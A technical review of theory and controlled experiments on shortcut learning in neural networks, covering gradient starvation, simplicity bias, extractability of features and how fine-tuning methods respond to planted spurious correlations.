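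Gradient descent on the logistic loss can produce a model that depends on a shortcut even when a model using only the stable feature would achieve the lowest possible loss on unlimited data. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to a preference for large margins, because a shortcut that agrees with most examples is an easy way to increase the margin on them. Giving conflicting examples more weight in the loss doesn't change the maximum-margin solution when the model can fit every example, but discarding some of the agreeing examples can. Puli and colleagues recommend a loss that favours equal margins on all examples, which discourages reliance on an imperfect shortcut because the shortcut raises some margins and lowers others.

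### Gradient starvation

The core gradient in the worked example fell to a quarter because another feature had already reduced the residuals. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formalized this effect in *Gradient Starvation*. They assumed the kernel regime and wrote the outputs as ŷ = Φθ, where θ contains the weights and each row of Φ is the gradient of one example's output with respect to them. They then multiplied each row by its example's label and took the singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix, USVᵀ.

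In this theory, a feature is one of the directions in V. The matching entry of S is the feature's strength s, and U records how much of the feature each example contains. The network's response z to a feature is the sum of its margins over the examples, each weighted by that amount. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

where the star marks the value at the end of training. Strengthening feature i then lowers the trained network's response to feature j, even though feature j itself has not changed.

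Theorem 2 of Pezeshki and colleagues covers two features with s₁² > s₂² that are slightly mixed in the examples. It states that dz₂*/ds₁² < 0, so the network learns less of the weaker feature as the stronger one grows. The proof assumes the kernel regime, two classes, the cross-entropy loss with a small penalty on the weights, and weak coupling between the features. The coupling is necessary because, if each feature occurred only in its own examples, fitting one would not change the residuals from which the other is learned. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to each pair when there are more features. However, the features in the theorem are directions in a space of gradients and need not correspond to concepts such as "water" or "hooked bill".

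The effect can be abrupt. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes with a narrow gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

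### Spectral decoupling

The theory suggests a remedy, which Pezeshki and colleagues call spectral decoupling. It replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the scores, so the loss becomes

Σ log(1 + e^(−yŷ)) + (λ/2) Σ ŷ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the equations for training with weight decay, the matrix US²Uᵀ ties the residual on one example to the residuals on all the others. With the penalty on scores, the strengths cancel and each residual follows its own equation. Fitting the agreeing examples then no longer slows learning from the rest.

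In the two-weight model, the penalty drives the spurious weight to zero only if the training data contains conflicting examples. With λ = 0.1, the loss on any single example is lowest at a margin of about 1.63. When the data includes conflicting examples, the optimum is a core weight of 3.27 and a spurious weight of zero, which gives every example this margin. Without conflicting examples, the penalty only makes both weights stop growing sooner. The core weight ends at 0.65 and the spurious weight at 1.31, so a conflicting example would have a margin of −0.98.

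Pezeshki and colleagues tested the spectral decoupling penalty on Coloured MNIST, where a network must tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digits' colour matched the label in 90% of images in one half of the training data, 80% in the other half, and only 10% in the test set. Because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, no classifier based on shape can exceed 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test set, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%.

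The network trained with the penalty still learned the colour. On blank images with colour alone, both networks scored 9.4%, which means both relied on the colour and predicted the wrong answer. The ordinary network made these predictions with near-total confidence. The penalised network was less confident, so the shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up 0.85% of the training data, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. A developer could probably expect somewhat smaller gains in practice, because the CelebA variant has four settings to tune, and the tuning for Coloured MNIST used the test environment, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut doesn't have.

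Controlling the margin doesn't remove every cause of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses a linear network trained on clustered data, with most examples in clusters that share the spurious attribute. In the kernel regime, the error splits into independent components along the kernel's eigenfunctions. Each component shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, κ is the eigenfunction's eigenvalue and t is time. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the eigenfunctions associated with those clusters first.

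A larger cluster also keeps more influence after training has converged. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on a cluster's direction is π/(V + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the two backgrounds of one class form clusters with 47.5% and 2.5% of the data. If V = 1, the weights for these clusters are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of 13. If V = 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.71, and if V = 0, they are equal.

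The reliance on the larger cluster therefore comes from the spread of the examples, and Lim and colleagues show that it can persist even when a method such as spectral decoupling controls the margin. The spectral decoupling penalty works completely in the two-weight model because the core feature there has no spread within a class. In their experiments extending the analysis to ResNet-18, an image network, shortcut labels predicted the answer less well than the true features did but aligned better with the top eigenfunctions.

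### Simplicity bias

Strength and frequency explain why a network would prefer one linear feature to another, but not why it would prefer a simple spurious pattern to a complicated core one. The tendency to learn the simpler pattern is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defined it exactly and made a strong claim about it that much of the later theory starts from.

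"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" (Shah et al., 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. A linear feature needs only one piece because positive examples lie on one side and negative examples on the other. A "slab" feature needs several because positive and negative regions alternate along its axis. The paper analyzes a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one three-region slab feature and many noise coordinates. Either feature alone determines the label, but the paper proves that a network trained by gradient descent soon relies almost entirely on the linear one. The weights on the slab feature hardly move from their random starting values and, in d dimensions, end up smaller than those on the linear feature by a factor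 of roughly √d.

Experiments with larger networks gave the same result. When the data contained one linear feature and 249 slab features, each a perfect predictor, randomising all 249 slab features did not change how the network ranked the examples. In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit from MNIST with a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

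A network can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features predict the label better. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks on data with a linear feature that could predict the label with 95% accuracy and several seven-region slab features that predicted it perfectly. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data, which fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the linear feature. Without the linear feature in the data, the same networks learned the slabs and reached 100%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

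Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited the images that join digits and photographs. It treated the top-ranked components of the networks' spectra as their most important features and found that networks generally do learn something about the photograph. A network can thus learn about a feature even if its output ignores it. The earlier test, which randomises one half of the image and checks whether the predictions change, measures only what the output depends on.

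### The XOR analysis, phase by phase

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) tracks the competition between a simple spurious feature and a complex core feature throughout training. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The first two numbers form the core feature. The label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so no linear classifier can use them. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a share λ of examples, and the remaining numbers are noise.

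The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, passes it on only if it is positive, and multiplies the result by a readout weight. All the weights start small and random, both layers train together on the logistic loss, and every batch contains new examples.

At the start of training, the incoming weight on the spurious feature and the readout weight have opposite signs in about half the neurons. The gradient moves the incoming weight towards the sign of the readout weight, because the loss falls when a neuron that pushes the output towards +1 responds to a spurious value of +1. The two signs agree in every neuron after a very brief first phase, on the order of √(log d / d)/η steps.

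The spurious weight then grows exponentially for about log log d/η steps, since each layer's growth speeds up the other's, as in the encoder example. The XOR signal also grows during this time, unsuppressed and at a rate of the same order. But it starts smaller by a factor of about √d, because it affects a neuron's output only when the noise is close enough to balanced for the first two numbers to determine whether the neuron is active. By the end of this phase, the network predicts almost entirely from the third number, with a positive margin on agreeing examples and a negative margin of similar size on conflicting ones.

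Most of training takes place in the last phase, in which the spurious weight w_sp follows

change in w_sp ≈ η w_sp (1 − λ − ψ(γ)),

where γ is the average size of the margin and ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) is the probability the model gives the right answer on a typical agreeing example. As that probability approaches 1, growth slows. The growth of the signal shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−γ), because the agreeing examples have almost no residual left to teach it. This is the same starvation as in the two-weight model, now in a network that learns its own features.

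The main theorem states that accuracy on agreeing examples then tends to 1 and accuracy on conflicting examples tends to 0 as d grows, even when the network has seen enough data to learn the XOR rule if the spurious feature were absent. The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so conflicting examples must become vanishingly rare as the dimension grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar need this condition only for the last phase. They prove the early takeover by the spurious feature for any constant λ below one half, but they prove the permanent suppression of the signal only under the stricter condition.

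### When the core feature catches up

If the share of conflicting examples, λ, stays constant, the spurious weight stops growing once ψ(γ) = 1 − λ, when the model's confidence in the spurious feature matches the feature's actual reliability. The margin is then γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ), the logarithm of the ratio of agreeing to conflicting examples. The same logarithm determined the final spurious weight in the two-weight model.

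The residual is now λ on agreeing examples and 1 − λ on conflicting ones. Weighted by its group's share of the data, each residual becomes λ(1 − λ). The two groups' contributions to the gradient cancel for the spurious feature but add for the core feature, which matches the label in both groups. The core signal therefore grows exponentially at rate R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*, where γ* comes from the size of the readout weight.

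Lemma 5.1 of LaBonte and Muthukumar turns this into a crossing time, at which the signal becomes as large as the spurious weight √γ*:

τ* = ln(√γ* / starting signal) / R.

For λ = 0.1, γ* is ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so the spurious weight is 1.48 and R is 0.396. With a starting signal of 0.01, the crossing time is ln(148)/0.396 ≈ 12.6. The table shows the same calculation for rarer conflicting examples.

| Share of conflicting examples | Spurious weight | Growth rate of the signal | Crossing time, in units of 1/η |
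|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.48 | 0.396 | 12.6 |
| 5% | 1.72 | 0.280 | 18.4 |
| 1% | 2.14 | 0.091 | 59.0 |
| 0.1% | 2.63 | 0.014 | 404 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, a crossing time of 12.6 is about 250 steps and one of 59 is about 1,180. Both times are counted from when the spurious weight reaches its plateau. If that weight also begins at 0.01, reaching the plateau takes roughly another 11 or 12 units of time.

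The lemma is idealised because it follows one representative neuron, drops the smaller terms and ignores how the growing signal affects the margins. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a proof for the full network as an open problem, but their simulations with 100 input dimensions broadly agree with the lemma. When λ was large enough, several neurons picked up the XOR signal around step 500, and the network then learned to classify both groups correctly, though it kept the spurious feature.

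Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about long training. They proved that in two-layer networks with small starting weights, the neurons that matter cluster early in training around a few directions, whose number doesn't depend on the network's width. For data with an XOR-like pattern and no separate spurious feature, they showed that the bias towards few features intensifies as the loss approaches zero. This result relies on an assumption about how a four-neuron network converges, which they checked by experiment. The two analyses are compatible because extra training helps the core feature only while some examples that need it still have a residual.

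### The compression account

A different explanation concerns the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the bits needed to specify a model and the bits needed to correct its predictions. For N examples, the total is

L(model) + N × (average bits per label).

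The description of the model has a fixed length, while the description of the labels grows with the number of examples, N. A simple shortcut therefore gives the shortest total description of a small dataset. A more complex and accurate feature gives a shorter one only when N is large enough that the feature shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the model.

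Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a background rule for the waterbird task takes 100 bits to specify and a bird rule takes 3,000. If the background predicts the label correctly in 95% of photographs, encoding each label takes 0.286 bits under the background rule and none under a perfect bird rule. The bird rule then gives the shorter total description once there are about 10,100 photographs. If the background is correct in 99% of photographs, each label needs only 0.081 bits under the background rule, and the bird rule gives the shorter description only from about 36,000 photographs.

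On this account, adding data can also lead a network to rely on a spurious feature. A third kind of model may predict even more accurately in training by identifying where each picture was taken, for instance from the camera's watermark. Because this model is complex, training favours it only at large N, and it fails in locations that were not in the training data. The core feature then dominates only at intermediate dataset sizes, with the network using a simple shortcut when N is smaller and a complex one when N is larger.

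Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on digit images with a planted colour and a planted watermark. They measured a model's description length by adding up the excess loss on new examples before training converged, which is lower when a network learns the model quickly. They then trained networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded the size at which the main feature changed. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across settings that varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks.

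The correlation is impressive, but it is not a fully independent test of the theory. Since "simple" here means "quickly learned by this kind of network", the theory predicts which feature a network will use partly from how fast the same kind of network learns each feature alone. The theory adds a prediction of how much faster a network must learn a feature to use it over a more accurate one. The networks also shifted gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only models that use one feature at a time.

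The compression account and the two-weight model predict different effects of extra data. In the two-weight model, doubling the dataset while keeping 5% of the examples conflicting changes nothing, because the average gradient stays the same. The core feature in that model is a single number, available from the start. In the experiments of Marty and colleagues, the network has to learn digit shapes from examples, and more examples make that easier. Extra data with the same share of conflicting examples should therefore help most when the network still has to learn the core feature.

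### The objection from pretraining

Most of this theory describes networks that start from random weights. Shah and colleagues, LaBonte and Muthukumar, and Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that these weights are small, and Marty and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch. A model about to be fine-tuned, however, may already encode the shape of a bird's bill as clearly as it encodes water, in which case the bill is no longer the complex feature.

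In the two-weight model, if the core feature has scale c instead of 0.5, the maximum-margin weights are in the ratio c to 1, and a conflicting example has a margin of (c² − 1)/(c² + 1) when agreeing examples have a margin of 1. This margin is −0.6 at c = 0.5 and +0.6 at c = 2, even if the training set contains no conflicting examples. A pretrained representation that made the core feature twice as large as the spurious one would therefore lead the model to classify conflicting examples correctly instead of incorrectly, without any change to the fine-tuning data.

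The objection weakens gradient starvation the least. Its theorem requires the kernel regime, and Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning sometimes comes close to it. The strengths s₁ and s₂ would then come from the pretrained model's gradients. The theorem doesn't depend on which feature is spurious, so a strong core feature can also starve a weak spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can help in this way by protecting the network from weak features that would lead to overfitting.

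The XOR analysis depends much more on its starting point. The XOR signal is hard to learn because it can't be read from any single direction in the input. If a pretrained layer already computed whether the first two numbers differ, the core feature would also be linear, and the outcome would depend on the scales and reliabilities of the two features, as in the two-weight model. Having only partly learned the core feature in pretraining helps less. In the crossing-time formula, raising the starting signal from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the time from 12.6 to 6.8 for λ = 0.1 and from 59 to 34 for λ = 0.01. The time depends on the starting signal only through a logarithm, so making the signal ten times larger shortens the time less than making conflicting examples ten times as common.

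Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lowers the description length of the robust model before fine-tuning begins, so that the model can learn complex features from smaller datasets. This is plausible, but the same argument applies to shortcut features. A model pretrained on varied photographs has also learned to recognise scenes, cameras and watermarks. If using these adds little description length, the model can learn the complicated shortcut from less data too, and the upper end of the window moves down along with the lower end.

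Direct evidence from pretrained models is mixed. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adjusted the strength of simplicity bias in CLIP models, measuring simplicity partly by a preference for coarse, low-frequency patterns. In fine-tuning tasks, models with a stronger bias did better on data that differed from the training set, while models with a weaker bias better resisted small input changes designed to fool them. The first result is evidence against the idea that simplicity bias is generally harmful under a shift in the data, but it is consistent with the theory of shortcuts, because a preference for simple features helps when those features still predict the label in the new data.

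Tsoy and Konstantinov's results suggest that pretraining a network to a very small loss may make it harder to fine-tune. If the bias towards few features intensifies as the loss approaches zero, the network may have fewer features left for a new task. Their experiments on images that join digits and photographs supported this hypothesis, though those images are far simpler than the data used to pretrain modern models.

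The theory therefore predicts that a feature will grow first and slow the learning of competing features if it is easy to read at the start of fine-tuning and agrees with most of the labels. How far the competing features recover depends on the number of conflicting examples and the length of training. How easy each feature is to read depends on the pretrained model. The equations take this as an input, so researchers have to measure it.

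## Controlled experiments: what models rely on when a correlation is planted

In a planted-correlation experiment, researchers choose a spurious feature and build a training set in which it predicts the label at a set rate. They fine-tune a model on this set and test it on examples where the feature predicts the wrong label. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, the rate is 95%. Other experiments vary the rate, the difficulty of the features or the training method, and keep the rest constant.

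In the simplest text experiments, each feature is either present or absent, so there are four kinds of example.

| Core feature | Spurious feature | Right answer | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Yes | Training and test |
| Absent | Absent | No | Training and test |
| Absent | Present | No | Training, in a share the experimenter sets, and test |
| Present | Absent | Yes | Test only |

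If the experimenter includes no conflicting examples in the training data, nothing in it distinguishes the two features. Examples with only the core feature are a stricter test than conflicting ones, because a model that learned to answer "yes" only when both features are present would fit the whole training set and still fail on the examples with only the core feature.

### The extractability rule

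Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, began with a puzzle about BERT, a language model from 2018. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy. The training data also favoured using this information over word overlap, since relying on overlap gave the wrong label for 10% of the examples with this kind of overlap.

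Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. One is the share of conflicting examples in the training data. The other is extractability, which they measured as a description length. A classifier trains on a small block of examples labelled by the feature, and its predictions determine how many bits it takes to encode the labels of the next block. The classifier then trains on both blocks, predicts a third, and so on. The total is low if a few examples are enough to detect the feature. Relative extractability is the ratio

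MDL(spurious) / MDL(core),

where MDL stands for minimum description length. A ratio above 1 means that the core feature is easier to detect.

They first tested the idea on a small network without pretraining, using 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. In every test, the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.26, and 200 conflicting examples, or 0.1% of the data, were enough to eliminate the errors. When the core feature was that the first number equalled the last, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when conflicting examples made up a large part of the training set.

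The main experiments fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019, to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. The core feature was a rule of grammar, such as agreement between subject and verb. The spurious feature was a simpler property that accompanied the grammatical sentences, such as length, tense or a particular word. Combining three grammatical constructions with several spurious features gave 20 datasets, each starting from 2,000 examples. The share of examples in which the two features conflicted ranged from 0% to 50%.

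For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues recorded the smallest conflicting share at which the model classified almost everything correctly (an F-score above 0.99). This share was smaller when the core feature was relatively easy to extract, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Where the core feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, the models used it even without conflicting examples. The two-weight model behaves the same way when its core feature is twice as large as the spurious one. BERT and T5 detected every core feature almost perfectly in isolation, so their failures can't be due to an inability to learn the grammar.

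The measure of extractability is not fully independent of the outcome it is used to predict. Lovering and colleagues trained the classifier without freezing any of the pretrained weights, so the measurement is itself a series of short fine-tuning runs. They found that if a model learns one feature faster than another in separate runs, it also tends to favour that feature when the same labels support both. This helps predict which feature a model will favour, but it doesn't show that the frozen representation determines the choice. An ordinary probe on frozen activations would have had its own problems, and *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) refers to extensive criticism of using such probes to quantify the linguistic information in a representation.

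Lovering and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that extractability is a cause. They compared different features, which may differ in more than extractability. To test for causation, one could make the same feature easier to extract, for instance by first training the model on a related task, and then check whether the model needs fewer conflicting examples.

### The rule under reinforcement learning

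Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether the rule also holds when a model learns from rewards. They gave GPT-2 the beginning of a film review to continue, and a second model scored how positive the result was. Positive text earned a high reward if the prompt contained the core feature; otherwise, negative text did. In one task, the core feature was a high rating at the start of the prompt, such as 8/10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating.

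The conflicting share that GPT-2 needed to earn high rewards on conflicting prompts followed the order that the rule predicts.

| Core feature in the prompt | Relative extractability | Conflicting share needed |
|---|---|---|
| An even number of spaces | 0.19 | 50% |
| A high rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A symbol such as a dollar sign (three tasks) | 1.33 to 5.64 | None |

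However, the figure for the number of spaces is weak evidence. Negative text is rewarded on every conflicting prompt and, with a conflicting share of 50%, on three-quarters of all training prompts. Cruz and colleagues found that rewards on prompts with both features fell sharply in this task, and suggest that GPT-2 had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Such a model would do well on conflicting prompts without having learned the core feature.

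In the rating task, rewards on prompts with only the core feature rose as the conflicting share increased, but in most of the harder tasks they did not. GPT-2 may have learned to treat each kind of training prompt separately, which would not help with a combination it had never seen. Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which the model failed to earn high rewards on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that a developer would discard such a model. This probably makes reward training look more predictable than it is.

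The results were similar for a larger GPT-2 and for a second set of tasks, on toxic text. Extractability therefore seems to matter for both kinds of training signal, at least in small models that can use either of two features.

### Feature strength

More recent experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, compared 37 text features in pairs. The features ranged from language (Spanish or English) and capital letters to emotional tone, harmful advice and lying. For each pair, the training set contained only two of the four possible combinations, so both features predicted the label perfectly. For example, one class contained computer code with Spanish text and the other contained English prose. When the experimenters then tested the model on English code and Spanish prose, it classified them by language.

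The experimenters ran 663 pairs of features, each with the correlation in both directions, and could predict most of the results from one number per feature, its strength. The model's preference for one feature over another, measured in log-odds, was roughly the difference between their strengths. Chess ratings predict the results of games in a similar way. When the experimenters estimated the strengths without a given pair, they could predict which of its two features the model would prefer in 92.4% of cases.

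Language and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim) were among the weakest. If the lies in a training set were more emotional than the truthful passages, a classifier meant to detect lies would probably detect emotion instead.

The experimenters also trained linear probes on the frozen activations, averaged over each passage, and ranked the features by how strongly the probes favoured them. This ranking correlated at only 0.63 with the ranking from fine-tuning, and the two methods' preferences across individual pairs correlated at 0.52. How strongly the probes favoured a feature depended almost entirely on how far it moved the average activations. Fine-tuning gave much more weight to brief marks in the text, such as a random string of characters, than their effect on the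 activations would suggest.

The feature that is easiest to read from the frozen representation is often not the one that fine-tuning picks up, which seems to count against the extractability rule. But much of the disagreement may come from which positions the probe reads. A single planted word has little effect on an average over a whole passage, but a language model can carry information about that word forward to the position where it gives its answer. Activation differences at that position had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the strengths from fine-tuning.

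Lovering and colleagues' classifier, which trains all the weights, would presumably also detect such marks easily, although the feature-strength experiments did not measure this. The rule therefore still holds in its original form, but it gives less support for predicting shortcuts with a low-compute probe on averaged activations.

The rule is harder to reconcile with cases in which reversing the correlation changed which feature the model used. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones classified by mood, but when the training set paired confidence with sadness instead, it classified by confidence. The two features were the same both times, so a fixed strength for each cannot explain the reversal. Results were also unstable when the features were nearly equal in strength. About 40% of those fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost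 every passage, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used.

These findings need independent replication. AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The write-up reports about 80% confidence in the overall account, but says that at least one conclusion is probably wrong.

### How many conflicting examples are enough

Studies that keep the training set at about the same size cannot separate the effect of the number of conflicting examples from that of their share. The feature-strength experiments also tested these effects separately and found that only the number mattered. This result is inconsistent with the two-weight model, in which doubling the dataset at a constant share changes nothing.

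The result is closer to the compression account of Marty and colleagues. In the earlier illustration of that account, the bird rule takes over once the training set contains about 500 conflicting photographs if they make up 5% of the set, or about 360 if they make up 1%. The required number falls by less than a third, although the share falls by a factor of five.

The experimenters also added every example of one conflicting combination to the training set, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested the model on the other combination. In the earlier example, this would mean also training on English code and testing on Spanish prose. The model then followed the weaker feature on the unseen combination in 69% of cases. The method failed consistently when the original difference in strength exceeded about 12.7 in log-odds, mostly for behaviours such as lying. A developer who adds only one kind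 of counterexample may therefore fix the errors on that kind but not on others.

### Varying the complexity of the spurious feature

A feature's extractability in a pretrained language model has many causes, so it is hard to vary on its own. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) controls feature complexity directly with artificial data. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. One type of feature, called a parity, is the product of a fixed set of entries, and it becomes harder to learn as the set grows. The XOR rule from the theory is a parity of two entries. In a typical experiment, the core feature was the product of ten entries, the spurious feature was the product of four others, and the two agreed in 90% of examples.

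Qiu and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units from random weights, with new examples at every step. The networks took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or agreed with the label more often. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. With unlimited data, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious feature agreed with the label in 99% of examples. With fixed datasets of tens of thousands of examples, networks that started more slowly often ended with lower accuracy.

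The delay was small until about 80% of examples agreed, then rose steeply. A formula from the same paper helps explain this. Once the network has learned to use the spurious feature as well as possible, the gradient on the core feature is 4a(1 − a) times what it would be without a correlation, where a is the share of agreeing examples.

| Agreeing examples | Core gradient, relative to no correlation | Training time if inversely proportional |
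|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.96 | 1.04 times |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 0.04 | 25 times |

This smooth curve could look like a threshold in an experiment. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the rise is also steep because the spurious feature has the larger gradient at the start only if the correlation is strong enough, and because a strong correlation makes the spurious feature harder to unlearn later.

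The networks learned the spurious feature first and the core feature afterwards when the features were parities, which a network tends to learn all at once. Qiu and colleagues also tested "staircase" features, in which learning the first entry makes the second easier to learn, and so on. With these, the networks learned parts of the spurious and core staircases at the same time. The researchers consider staircases more like real data, so a clear early phase of shortcut learning may be less common than experiments with very simple shortcuts suggest.

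### Separate subnetworks and persistent features

Qiu and colleagues found two groups of neurons in the networks trained on artificial data. Neurons in the first group developed large weights on the entries of the spurious feature early in training and kept them. Neurons in the second group learned the core feature later, and most of them had not responded to the spurious feature at the start. A four-layer network showed the same division, and neurons in each group received input mainly from neurons of the same group in the layer below.

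The evidence for separate subnetworks in image models is weaker. Qiu and colleagues retrained the readout of a Waterbirds model twice, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. The bird readout gave substantial weight to 135 neurons and the background readout to 72, with six in common. But random selections of 135 and 72 from the 1,622 neurons active before retraining would also share about six. For CelebA, the overlap was 12 neurons, and the same calculation gives about 14. These counts show that the two features do not depend on the same few neurons, but they are no evidence that training actively separates them.

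The network usually retained the spurious feature after learning the core one. When the correlation was strong, a new readout could still recover the spurious feature after long training, and the original readout still gave it weight. Penalising large weights did not prevent this. When the two features agreed in only about 60% of examples, the spurious feature faded as the network learned the core one. Qiu and colleagues argue that the weight on the spurious feature would reach zero only in the limit of unlimited training, whereas in the two-weight model it levels off at a positive value, so on either account some weight remains when a real training run ends.

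If different neurons encode the core and spurious features, a new readout can use one feature without the other. In the parity experiments, retraining the readout on balanced data reduced the average weight on the spurious neurons from 0.97 to 0.01, and on the core neurons from 1.53 to 0.57. This may be how Izmailov and colleagues improved their Waterbirds model without changing its representation.

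Pretraining made a large difference in the image experiments. Qiu and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 that started from random weights with one pretrained on ImageNet, using images that join a digit with a photograph of a vehicle. The pretrained network relied little on the digits throughout training, whether the digits were easy or hard to tell apart, and even when they agreed with nearly all the labels. This fits the extractability rule, because pretraining on photographs probably made the vehicles easy to recognise. The delays may therefore be shorter than in the artificial experiments when a developer fine-tunes a model that already encodes the core feature well.

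### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with two preference-based methods, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO learns from individual answers marked as good or bad, rather than from pairs of answers. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights on nine datasets, and planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples.

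Some patterns added an irrelevant feature to the correct answers, such as a date. Others restricted the data to an unusually narrow range. In one mathematics dataset, the questions ended with an extra division so that every correct answer fell between 1 and 5. The table gives average accuracy across the three models with the pattern in 10% and 90% of examples.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
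|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: solutions contain a common word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: answers contain a keyword | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents: answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: answers come from later in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
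| Documents: every answer is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: only three words allowed | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

In the two remaining instruction tasks, SFT scored zero in both conditions and the other methods did little better, so those tasks are uninformative.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference-based methods are more robust in mathematics and that SFT is stronger at answering questions about documents. The accuracies in the table fit this conclusion, but most of the differences between the methods were already present when the pattern affected only 10% of the examples. The change in accuracy as that share rises from 10% to 90% is a better measure of the pattern's effect, and by that measure SFT was the most vulnerable method in the document tasks. When the training answers were "no answer", its accuracy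 fell by 35.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for KTO and 2.5 for DPO. SFT trains the model to reproduce the target answers directly, so a dataset dominated by one answer teaches the model to give that answer.

Shuieh and colleagues also used different training settings for each method. They ran SFT for three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, but DPO and KTO for only one pass, at 0.000003 and 0.000005. SFT therefore probably changed the weights much more, which could explain part of its larger response to the planted patterns. The study also has no condition without planted patterns, so it cannot show how much damage the 10% condition had already done.

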